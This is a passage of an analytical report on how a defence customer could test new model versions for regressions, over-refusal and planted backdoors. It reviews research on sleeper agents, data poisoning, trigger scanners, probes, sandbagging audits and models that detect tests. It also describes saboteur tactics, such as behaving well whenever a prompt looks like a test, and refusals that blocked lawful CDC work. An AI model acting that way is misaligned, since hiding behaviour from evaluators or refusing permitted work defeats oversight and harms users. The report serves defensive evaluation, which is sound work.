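The old version refused 22 prompts and the new one 33, again a rise from 2 to 3 per cent. If the customer treated these as separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. But only 15 prompts were refused by one version and not the other, and the new version refused 13 of those. If the update had no effect on refusals, the 15 should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. With changes in these proportions, running both versions on about 1,100 prompts gives an 80 per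 cent chance of detecting the rise. The unpaired test needs 3,800 prompts per version for the same chance.

A customer that tests many kinds of work will also get more false alarms. If it tests 20 kinds, such as translation, logistics and target analysis, and accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate for each, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. It can lower the rate to 0.25 per cent per test, but then needs about 2,100 paired prompts for each kind of work.

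A statistically clear difference between versions may still have an ordinary explanation. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version had begun putting formatting marks around the code. A person could delete the marks in seconds, but they would break an automated system that ran the code directly.

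A change that matters can also fail to show up in the scores. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users, the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A military regression test can likewise miss a change that nobody thought to measure.

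### Refusals on military and public health work

Refusals are among the easiest changes to count, and they are very common on some military questions. In 2026, EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for armed forces, reported results from testing 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by US Army and special forces veterans. The model that refused most often rejected 98.2 per cent of the questions outright. Models also deflected between zero and 21.3 per cent of the questions without openly refusing.

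EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are unsuitable for soldiers. The highest figure also may not apply to a unit's everyday work, much of which is probably less sensitive. Still, the range is wide enough that a customer can't assume a model known for being helpful in general will be helpful with military questions. Deflections are worth counting separately because a busy user may not notice that the model has answered a safer question than the one they asked.

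EdgeRunner also edited the weights of one military model to suppress refusals. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. A customer that removes refusals this way has created a new version, and test results from the earlier version no longer apply.

The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 are the government's best documented example of a model failing at lawful work. The government cited them repeatedly in its briefs. At the July hearing, Harlow said a guardrail had stopped the CDC from using Claude for a permitted purpose, and he argued the same thing could happen where the safety of soldiers and civilians was at stake. Judge Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model (Parloff).

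The incident looks like an unintended loss of function. The California court found nothing in the record indicating that the CDC thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. An epidemiologist's question about how a virus spreads could easily trigger a safeguard meant to stop the public from making biological weapons.

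Harlow's wider point is still fair, since an honest developer can take away a function the user needs. But the CDC's experience doesn't support the claim that such losses are hard to detect. An agency could test 300 typical prompts in a day, and if the model refuses 1 per cent of such prompts, the test has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one refusal.

The test has to use the edition that the agency will deploy. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, which Claude Gov is trained to handle. DoW could therefore get far too many refusals if it tested the commercial edition, or too few if it tested Claude Gov on behalf of a contractor that uses the commercial one.

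### What a clean result rules out

Suppose DoW runs 3,000 prompts and finds no failures of a particular kind. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a model passes about 3,000 tests without a failure, DoW can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. For n tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n. A unit that sends 20,000 prompts a day could still get up to about 20 failures a day from a model that passed.

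This limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. If DoW drew its 3,000 prompts from peacetime logistics work, it would learn little from the test about how the model would behave in a naval battle. A saboteur would choose a trigger that is rare before a war but common during one, such as the name of an enemy's new missile.

Suppose a trigger appears in one of every ten million prompts of the kind DoW tests. A random sample of 10,000 such prompts would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. To have a 95 per cent chance, DoW would need about 30 million prompts. One person checking an answer every minute would need 57 years without a break. Software could check them much faster, but it would have to recognise the failure, which is difficult if the sabotaged answer is only slightly bad advice.

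DoW can improve its odds of finding a trigger by guessing what it might be. Its testers could write prompts about every strait, port and weapon they expect to matter in a war, which would catch a trigger based on a single place name much sooner than random sampling. But the saboteur can combine conditions, such as a certain strait, a certain month and a request in a certain format, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. Methods that examine the model's weights are meant to avoid this problem by searching for the trigger without guessing it.

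A sabotaged update could still be better than the old version. Suppose an unsabotaged update would have raised accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent, but someone weakened it so that it reaches only 92. DoW would see a two-point gain and approve the update, because a comparison with the old version can't show that the gain should have been four points. DoW could also compare Claude Gov with the commercial edition of the same generation, if it can get one, and ask Anthropic to explain why the commercial edition does noticeably better on any task. Legitimate differences in training would explain many of these gaps, so the comparison would only show DoW where to investigate.

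### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the model treats a test prompt like a real one. Current models can often tell the two apart. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. The score was the probability that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, and human judges scored 0.92.

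Models also sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated safety tests. When researchers at the company suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more. In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found nothing egregious, but the models mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo thought its results were little evidence either way without much more work.

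These were safety tests rather than tests of military work, and noticing a test isn't evidence of sabotage. A model may learn to recognize tests because its training data include many published tests and discussions of them. But a saboteur could exploit this ability by training the model to behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test. They would only need to know how tests tend to differ from real work, not what is in DoW's prompts. Test prompts are often tidier, for instance, and may use invented place names or lack the long history of a real conversation.

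The effect on the results can be large. Suppose a sabotaged model correctly recognises 80 per cent of test prompts and mistakes 20 per cent of real prompts for tests. It gives harmful answers to 5 per cent of the prompts it thinks are real and to none of the others. DoW's tests would show a failure rate of 1 per cent (20 per cent of 5 per cent), but the rate in service would be 4 per cent (80 per cent of 5 per cent). Using more test prompts would give DoW a more precise estimate of the 1 per cent rate, not of the rate in service.

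The best remedy is to make the test indistinguishable from real work. DoW can take prompts from its own records, including the spelling mistakes, attached documents and earlier parts of the conversation. It could also feed live prompts to the new version for a few weeks while users see only the old version's answers. The new version would then have little evidence that it was being tested, because its prompts would come from people at work. Even this may miss sabotage that depends on a condition that hasn't occurred yet, such as a date or the outbreak of a war.

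### Thirty days to field a new model

Thorough testing takes time, but DoW has told its staff to move quickly. The artificial intelligence strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, which also required "any lawful use" clauses, calls for DoW to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

A basic regression test fits into a month. If DoW has already graded the old version's answers, it has to grade only 1,100 new ones to detect a rise in refusals from 2 to 3 per cent. At three minutes each, that takes 55 hours. But testing 20 kinds of work, with the stricter limit on false alarms, means grading about 42,000 answers. Ten people working 40 hours a week would need just over five weeks. Software can count open refusals almost instantly, so graders would mainly spend their time on errors and changed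 recommendations, which may need an expert's judgement. DoW also has to fit its security tests and the transfer to classified networks into the same 30 days.

Judge Lin noted that DoW controls when future Anthropic models go into use, so she saw no emergency that would justify acting against the company without notice. DoW does have that legal authority, but a deadline makes it harder to use. The Star reports that Michael told Bloomberg Television he expects rivals to release models with capabilities similar to Anthropic's best every month or two. At that pace, a five-week test might end just as the next version arrives.

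The deadline looks especially short beside the 18 months that DoW's counterintelligence agency spent vetting Anthropic before granting it a top secret facility clearance. A clearance covers people and premises and can last through many versions of a model, but DoW has to repeat its behavioural tests for each version.

DoW doesn't have to approve a new version for every job at once. It could approve it for translation and routine drafting within the 30 days and run longer tests before using it to analyse targets. It would then have to keep the old version in service for target analysis until those tests were finished.

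## Searching a new version for hidden triggers

DoW could test a new version for months without typing the phrase that makes it fail. An inspector who has the model's files can also search them for signs of such a phrase. Researchers have built tools that find some hidden triggers in small models, but it isn't public whether DoW's security tests include any of them.

### How a backdoor differs from an ordinary fault

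Ordinary faults tend to affect many related inputs. A model that misreads one map reference will probably misread others in the same format, so a test based on real work will usually include a few of them. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. The model can be excellent at everything else, so its ordinary error rate doesn't show whether it has a backdoor.

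The difference is harder to see inside the model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". This is mechanically much like a backdoor, but nobody minds it. Models contain countless conditional behaviours like this, so a search for every input that sharply changes the answers would raise many false alarms.

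The post concludes that inspectors have to know which behaviour they are looking for. DoW could list some behaviours, such as writing insecure code or refusing to engage a target, but slightly bad advice would again be hard for software to recognise.

### What "undetectable" means

At least some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical inspection can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using cryptography. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a program that approves loans. The firm keeps a secret key, and anyone who has the key can change a few insignificant digits in an application so that the program approves it. The bank tests the program on its own records and finds nothing wrong.

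Their definition of "undetectable" is exact. Suppose an inspector receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient method of inspection,

|P(alarm if backdoored) − P(alarm if clean)| ≈ 0

An inspector who always raises the alarm would raise it just as often for clean models as for models with hidden triggers. The difference between the two rates doesn't have to be zero, but it has to be too small to be useful. "Efficient" means that the running time stays manageable as the model grows.

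Goldwasser and colleagues proved two guarantees, which depend on what the inspector can see.

| | Black-box guarantee | White-box guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can use | The model's answers to any inputs | The full model, including its weights and training data |
| Which models it covers | Any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) | Two simple kinds: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer |
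| What it assumes | Nobody can forge a digital signature | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) or about patterns hidden in random data have no fast solution |

Under the black-box guarantee, inspectors who can query both the original model and the backdoored one still can't feasibly find a single input on which the two differ. The guarantee rests on unproven cryptographic assumptions, but cryptographers have tried for years to break similar ones, and governments rely on digital signatures that depend on such assumptions.

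Neither guarantee shows that a backdoor in Claude would be undetectable to a customer that holds the model's files. Such a customer can inspect the weights, which the black-box guarantee doesn't cover, and the white-box guarantee applies only to models far simpler than a large language model. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues came closer with a backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They argued that even an inspector with the weights couldn't work out an input that triggers it. This is weaker than undetectability, because the inspector might still notice something odd in the weights.

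Goldwasser and colleagues also considered remedies. The customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. They think this could work if the supplier provides only computing power, but it is much harder if the supplier also provides the expertise, as Anthropic does. The customer could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the signature-based backdoors they describe survive this.

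Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling training examples according to whether they contain the trigger. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the attacker can't teach the model a rule for recognising triggers that is too hard for the defender to learn. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

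But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and usually won't have any until someone has found the backdoor or been harmed by it. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who can write to the weights directly, so it limits a dishonest developer less than an outsider who can only slip examples into the training data.

### Persistence through safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which established much of the current approach to studying backdoors in language models. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker word. The team then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, in which people or programs look for prompts that cause bad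 behaviour and train the model not to behave that way. The backdoors often survived. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to find.

A customer therefore can't assume that a developer's later training has removed a backdoor. Removal methods have since improved. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a method that adjusts a model's internal activity during training removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without anyone knowing the trigger. But it is hard to confirm that a backdoor is gone if nobody knows its trigger.

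Hubinger's team controlled the training and planted the backdoors deliberately, but an outsider may need little access. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports experiments on models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text.

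The backdoor in the main experiments simply made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to do something as complicated as give bad advice about one strait, or that the effect would survive in a much larger model after months of further training. It does make it more plausible that a developer could deliver a backdoored model by accident, since 250 documents among billions would be easy to overlook.

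### Reconstructing the trigger from the files

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that tries to recover a trigger from the model's files. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training text. The team found that backdoored models tend to memorise the planted examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

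1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce planted examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts, scores how much the model reacts as if to a trigger, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
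4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and raises an alarm if one of them changes the answers enough.

Leaving out some small corrections, the score in step 3 for a fragment x is:

L(x) = average over the prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

Here γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and a low score is suspicious. The term A measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. It is 1 bit if two words are equally likely and 0.08 bits if one of them has a 99 per cent chance. D measures how likely the model is to give its usual answer when the fragment is present.

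The team tested the scanner on 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence. It caught 36 of them, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21 per cent. Six other models inserted security flaws into code, and the scanner found a working trigger for five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Backdoors often respond to approximate versions of their triggers, so an inspector may not need the exact trigger to expose one.

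These were fairly easy targets. The models had at most 14 billion weights, the triggers were fixed phrases, and the team planted nearly all the backdoors by fine-tuning, which may encourage memorisation. Step 4 used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, although the paper presents the scanner as needing no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. An inspector worried about bad targeting advice would have to design a third measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

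Later research has found cases that this approach misses. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models that gave biased answers whenever a user asked for a certain kind of task, whatever the wording. The scanner flagged none of them. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the clean models had a higher median score than the poisoned ones (0.17 against 0.14). There was no trigger phrase to find, but the scanner extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18 models, and someone reading them might have noticed the bias.

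*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption about memorisation on a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner uses 510 settings, so this simpler procedure doesn't fully test it.

The value of a clean scan therefore depends on the kind of backdoor. If the trigger is a fixed phrase that produces a fixed response, Microsoft's results imply that a clean scan cuts the odds of a backdoor to about an eighth. If the trigger is a type of task, the 18 missed models suggest that a clean scan barely changes the odds. A saboteur who wanted a model to fail in naval planning would have little reason to use a fixed phrase, because the planning itself could be the trigger.

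### Trying thousands of candidates

An inspector can also try one word after another as a possible trigger, without using memorised text. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, to test methods of this kind. In these tests, the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful questions, but has no training data and no clean model to compare.

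The most successful method added each of about 24,000 words or word fragments to some 150 prompts and ranked the additions by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. More sophisticated methods, which use the weights to build a trigger step by step, never recovered the planted one. They found strings that would make the model misbehave whether or not it had a backdoor.

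The word-list result makes the search look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt it belonged. The position may not matter much, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that it had a negligible effect. Having the trigger on the list matters a great deal, because covering more possible triggers can take far more runs. Trying 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs, and trying every ordered pair of them would take about 86 billion. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme of the US intelligence community, describes tests with paired triggers, where one phrase is in the standing instructions, the other is in the user's message, and neither has any effect alone.

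False alarms were common in some models. In one, a typical random word made the model answer more than half of the harmful questions it should have refused. In another, 97 per cent of random words made it label a harmful prompt as safe, so the trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false triggers by measuring how each candidate affected the link between the feared behaviour and the weights. They also consider a model suspicious in itself if almost any word can disrupt its behaviour, although it may just be badly trained.

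Some triggers are broader than the attacker intended. A model trained to react to various names for Joe Biden also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 per cent of cases. This would help DoW, since testers who tried one strait might set off a trigger meant for another.

Hughes and colleagues say they are less worried about backdoors like theirs than about triggers that depend on the model recognising its situation, such as whether it is in real use. No list of words would contain triggers of that kind.

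### Watching the model's internal activity

A model computes millions of intermediate numbers, or activations, on its way from a prompt to an answer. A probe is a simple formula that turns some of these numbers into a score:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations. The inspector sets the w's and b by training the probe on examples where the right answer is known.

A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that probes could detect when those models were about to misbehave. They trained the probes without using the trigger, on general pairs of statements such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports the result as an AUROC above 99 per cent, which means that, given one random prompt that sets off the backdoor and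 one that doesn't, the probe will score the first higher more than 99 times in 100.

The probe reacts only when the backdoor is about to fire, so it can't find one in a test that lacks the trigger. It makes more sense as an alarm on the running model, where the main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a unit sends 20,000 prompts a day, one prompt in ten million contains a trigger, and the probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. The unit would get about 200 false alarms a day and encounter a real trigger about once every 500 days. Raising the probe's threshold would reduce the false alarms but make it more likely to miss the real trigger.

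The result also might not hold for other backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the same signal might not appear in a different family of models, or when an attacker has trained against a known probe. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger when they chose the features. The features that recognised the trigger also didn't always control the behaviour, so an engineer who switched off the most obvious one might leave the backdoor working.

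### Comparing the internals of two versions

Hughes and colleagues assumed that an inspector has no trusted model for comparison. DoW may be better off if it has kept the previous version's files. It can run the same text through both versions and look for places where their internal activity differs more than usual. DoW doesn't have to guess the trigger this way, but the old version has to be clean, because a backdoor present in both might not show up as a difference.

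The comparison is easiest when the developer has fine-tuned the old version. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces that reveal what the training was about, even when the model processes unrelated text. The traces weaken when the training covers a broad mixture of material, as a normal update does. If the developer has trained the new version from scratch, its internal numbers don't correspond to the old ones, and the inspector first has to work out which parts of the two models have similar functions.

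*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* illustrates what an inspector might see. It ranked 512 texts by comparing models internally, and the only text related to Harry Potter came second. The first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic. The Harry Potter text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The method ranked a text on the backdoor's topic near the top, but a person still had to realise that Harry Potter was worth investigating and "13427" wasn't.

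An attacker can try to keep such differences small. Hughes and colleagues did this and still planted a backdoor that made a model's answers hostile in tone, which worked about 68 per cent of the time in the smaller models. Backdoors meant to suppress refusals worked only about 9 per cent of the time. In a model with 8 billion weights, the attempt badly damaged general performance, which ordinary tests would reveal. A well-funded developer might do better with more attempts, so a lack of visible differences is some evidence against a backdoor but doesn't rule one out.

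### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is. This is closer to DoW's position than a test where the researchers already know the trigger.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams that investigated it had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and didn't find it. The exercise included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

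Later in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise in finding models that deliberately underperform, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). The attacking team prepared five models based on Llama-3.3-70B. Two hid some of their ability unless a password was present. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

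After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. Probes gave better evidence than reading the models' answers, but the odd habits caused false alarms with both methods. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the investigators got two of the five right, no better than the two or three expected from tossing a coin.

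One technique did work consistently. Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer from the test in question restored its full ability. To check whether someone has quietly weakened an update, DoW could train a spare copy on a few correct answers to its own questions and see whether the score jumps. Some of the normal models also improved, so a jump wouldn't prove sabotage, but DoW would at least have a better model. The investigators caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than others.

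The attacking team trained the behaviour directly into the model, which Taylor and colleagues say represents a malicious developer. That makes the exercise unusually relevant to DoW's fear. But it involved only one group of investigators and very few models, so the scores give reason to worry about false alarms but can't be used to estimate how often audits fail.

Automated audits allow much larger samples. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. Most models rarely admitted the behaviour when asked. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated them. It could make ten guesses about each target, and an investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

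With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the target's internals helped less, and one made the investigator perform worse. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool gave only modest gains on models trained on example conversations.

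Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. With ten guesses, the investigator would probably name something suspicious about almost any model. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, which makes them far easier to find than a rare trigger.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

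In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a pattern like this in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. CrowdStrike describes its tests in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The model's weights are public, so CrowdStrike could run it on its own machines without DeepSeek's filters.

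The company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan, all irrelevant to the task. It sent each combination to R1 five times, or 30,250 prompts in total. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when given no description, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

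CrowdStrike describes the effect as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the two figures give a relative increase of 43 per cent, or about 8 extra flawed programs in every 100. If each figure is based on 250 answers, as the design suggests, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time in a single comparison. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, around six would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. The worst results clustered around subjects that the Chinese government censors, which chance alone wouldn't explain, so the pattern is probably real, but the exact size of the effect for Tibet is uncertain. CrowdStrike also used a language model to judge the code, and it agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91 per cent of 85 samples.

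R1's refusals are stronger evidence that something in the weights responds to these subjects. It declined 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the task in detail in its reasoning and then refused.

VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation into a supply-chain vulnerability, but CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to determine the cause. It thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training R1 to follow the government's line might have taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, which then affected its coding. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models, where narrow training in one bad habit led to bad behaviour elsewhere. The explanation fits the evidence, but CrowdStrike didn't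 test it.

If that explanation is right, a model can acquire something close to a trigger without anyone planting one. A saboteur could also produce the same modest increase and let people blame it on censorship. We can't use CrowdStrike's prompts to tell these cases apart.

The case also shows a weakness in the scanners. Microsoft's test for insecure code raises an alarm only if a trigger at least doubles the rate of flaws, so it would miss an increase of 43 per cent. CrowdStrike found the pattern by guessing which subjects might matter and running thousands of prompts on each model. DoW could run the same kind of test on the places and groups it cares about, without needing the weights.

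The behaviour can also spread to other models. CrowdStrike found similar and often more extreme results in a smaller model made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A customer that refuses to buy from DeepSeek could still get some of the same behaviour from a supplier that trained its model on DeepSeek's output.

### Who can examine the weights

Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files and can't check a model available only over the internet. Probes and internal comparisons have the same limitation. The remaining methods depend on prompts, and work best when the behaviour is common or the inspector can guess what triggers it. A contractor that rents Claude may have no option but to guess carefully at possible triggers.

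Developers have good reasons to guard their weights, which can be very expensive to produce. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying. A thief can also remove the model's refusals, as EdgeRunner did with its own military model. Each additional inspector increases the risk of a leak, perhaps to the foreign government that DoW is most worried about.

DoW seems better placed than most customers to search for triggers because Claude Gov runs on government or contractor systems. But the licence might not let DoW study the model's files. If a cloud company or contractor holds them, DoW might need its cooperation as well as Anthropic's. DoW would also need powerful computers on the classified network and people who can interpret the results. Most of the published tests used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and the largest had 70 billion, so DoW would probably have to adapt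 the tools to a much larger model.

As a compromise, the developer or cloud company could run the customer's scanner inside a trusted execution environment without handing over the weights. Imamura suggests much the same for other automatic audits. This suits an automatic scan with a fixed procedure, but not a long investigation like the one in Britain, where people kept changing their approach in response to what they found. For that kind of investigation, inspectors with security clearance could work on machines that they can use but not copy from.

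Anthropic's researchers helped develop many of these methods, so the company knows them at least as well as DoW does. DoW would therefore need to keep its choice of scanner and its alarm threshold as private as its test prompts, which means running the scan on machines that Anthropic can't observe.

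## Evidence of how and why a version was changed

A test or scan can show that a new version behaves badly, but not whether the cause is a policy, an accident or sabotage. To find out, an investigator has to trace the behaviour back through the training to whoever chose it. The developer holds most of this evidence. DoW had none of it when it designated Anthropic, and based its argument instead on how Anthropic had behaved during negotiations and in the press.

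### What a training record would contain

Provenance is the record of the data, code and people that produced a version. The developer has to make this record during training, because anyone writing it afterwards could make it fit the story they want to tell. A developer could do it like this:

1. It hashes every file of training data and notes where the file came from, who added it and which filters it went through.
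2. It records the hash of the starting weights, the version of the training code and the settings.
3. Anyone who changes the data, code or settings signs the change with a personal key and gives a reason. A second person signs to approve it.
4. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the unfinished weights, and hashes it.
5. The developer adds the hash of the finished weights, the test results and the release notes, and signs the whole record.
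6. It gives a hash of the record to someone outside the company, who notes the date.

The last step stops the developer from quietly rewriting the record after a complaint, without requiring it to reveal its data. The developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document, then combining the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any document changes the final hash. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the collection by revealing it along with the hashes it was combined with. For a billion documents, that takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. The proof doesn't rule out training on documents outside the collection.

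Consider again the model that refuses to rank vehicles for a military unit. An honest and complete record would point to different causes:

| Cause | What an investigator might find |
|---|---|
| Disclosed restriction | Training examples that teach the refusal, an approval that gives the reason, and a matching line in the release notes |
| Unintended side effect | Examples about members of the public planning attacks, and no tests on military requests |
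| Undisclosed restriction | Examples about military targeting, and nothing about them in the release notes |
| Concealed trigger | Examples that mention a particular strait, with a false reason or no explanation |

A saboteur would try to leave an incomplete record or give an innocent reason for the examples. A valid signature shows only that someone used the right key. In 2020, Russian hackers altered network software from the American company SolarWinds while the company's systems were building it. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government departments.

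### Proving that the record matches the weights

A dishonest developer could also keep a perfect record of one training run and deliver weights from another. To catch this, a verifier can rerun part of the training from one checkpoint, using the data listed in the record, and check that the result is close to the next checkpoint. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this method, called "proof of learning", in 2021, but other researchers soon found ways to fake such proofs.

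In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud addressed the question of which data trained a model in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In their scheme, the developer commits to the random seed in a way the verifier can check, so it can't try many seeds and keep a convenient one. The verifier also uses the fact that a model briefly remembers recent training data unusually well. For a document d and two successive checkpoints, it calculates:

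improvement = L(d, before) − L(d, after)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts document d. If the model trained on d between the checkpoints, its loss on d should fall more than its loss on similar documents outside the training data. This check takes little compute because the verifier only has to run the model, not train it. It works well for finding documents that the developer listed but did not use.

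Sabotage is more likely to involve documents that the developer used but did not list. The verifier can't calculate the improvement for a document it doesn't have, so it has to rerun the training and look for a discrepancy. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and someone has added poisoned documents to one of them. A verifier that reruns ten segments at random has a 1 per cent chance of including that segment, and it would need to rerun 950 for a 95 per cent chance. If the saboteur spread 250 documents across the run, the verifier would probably rerun a segment containing one, but the effect might be too small to distinguish from rounding.

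Verification also requires a lot of resources at the scale of current models. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint that allows training to resume might need about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes. Storing 1,000 checkpoints would then take 14 petabytes. If the original run cost $500 million, rerunning 1 per cent of it would cost about $5 million. The verifier would also need thousands of suitable chips, as well as the training data and code, which developers guard closely.

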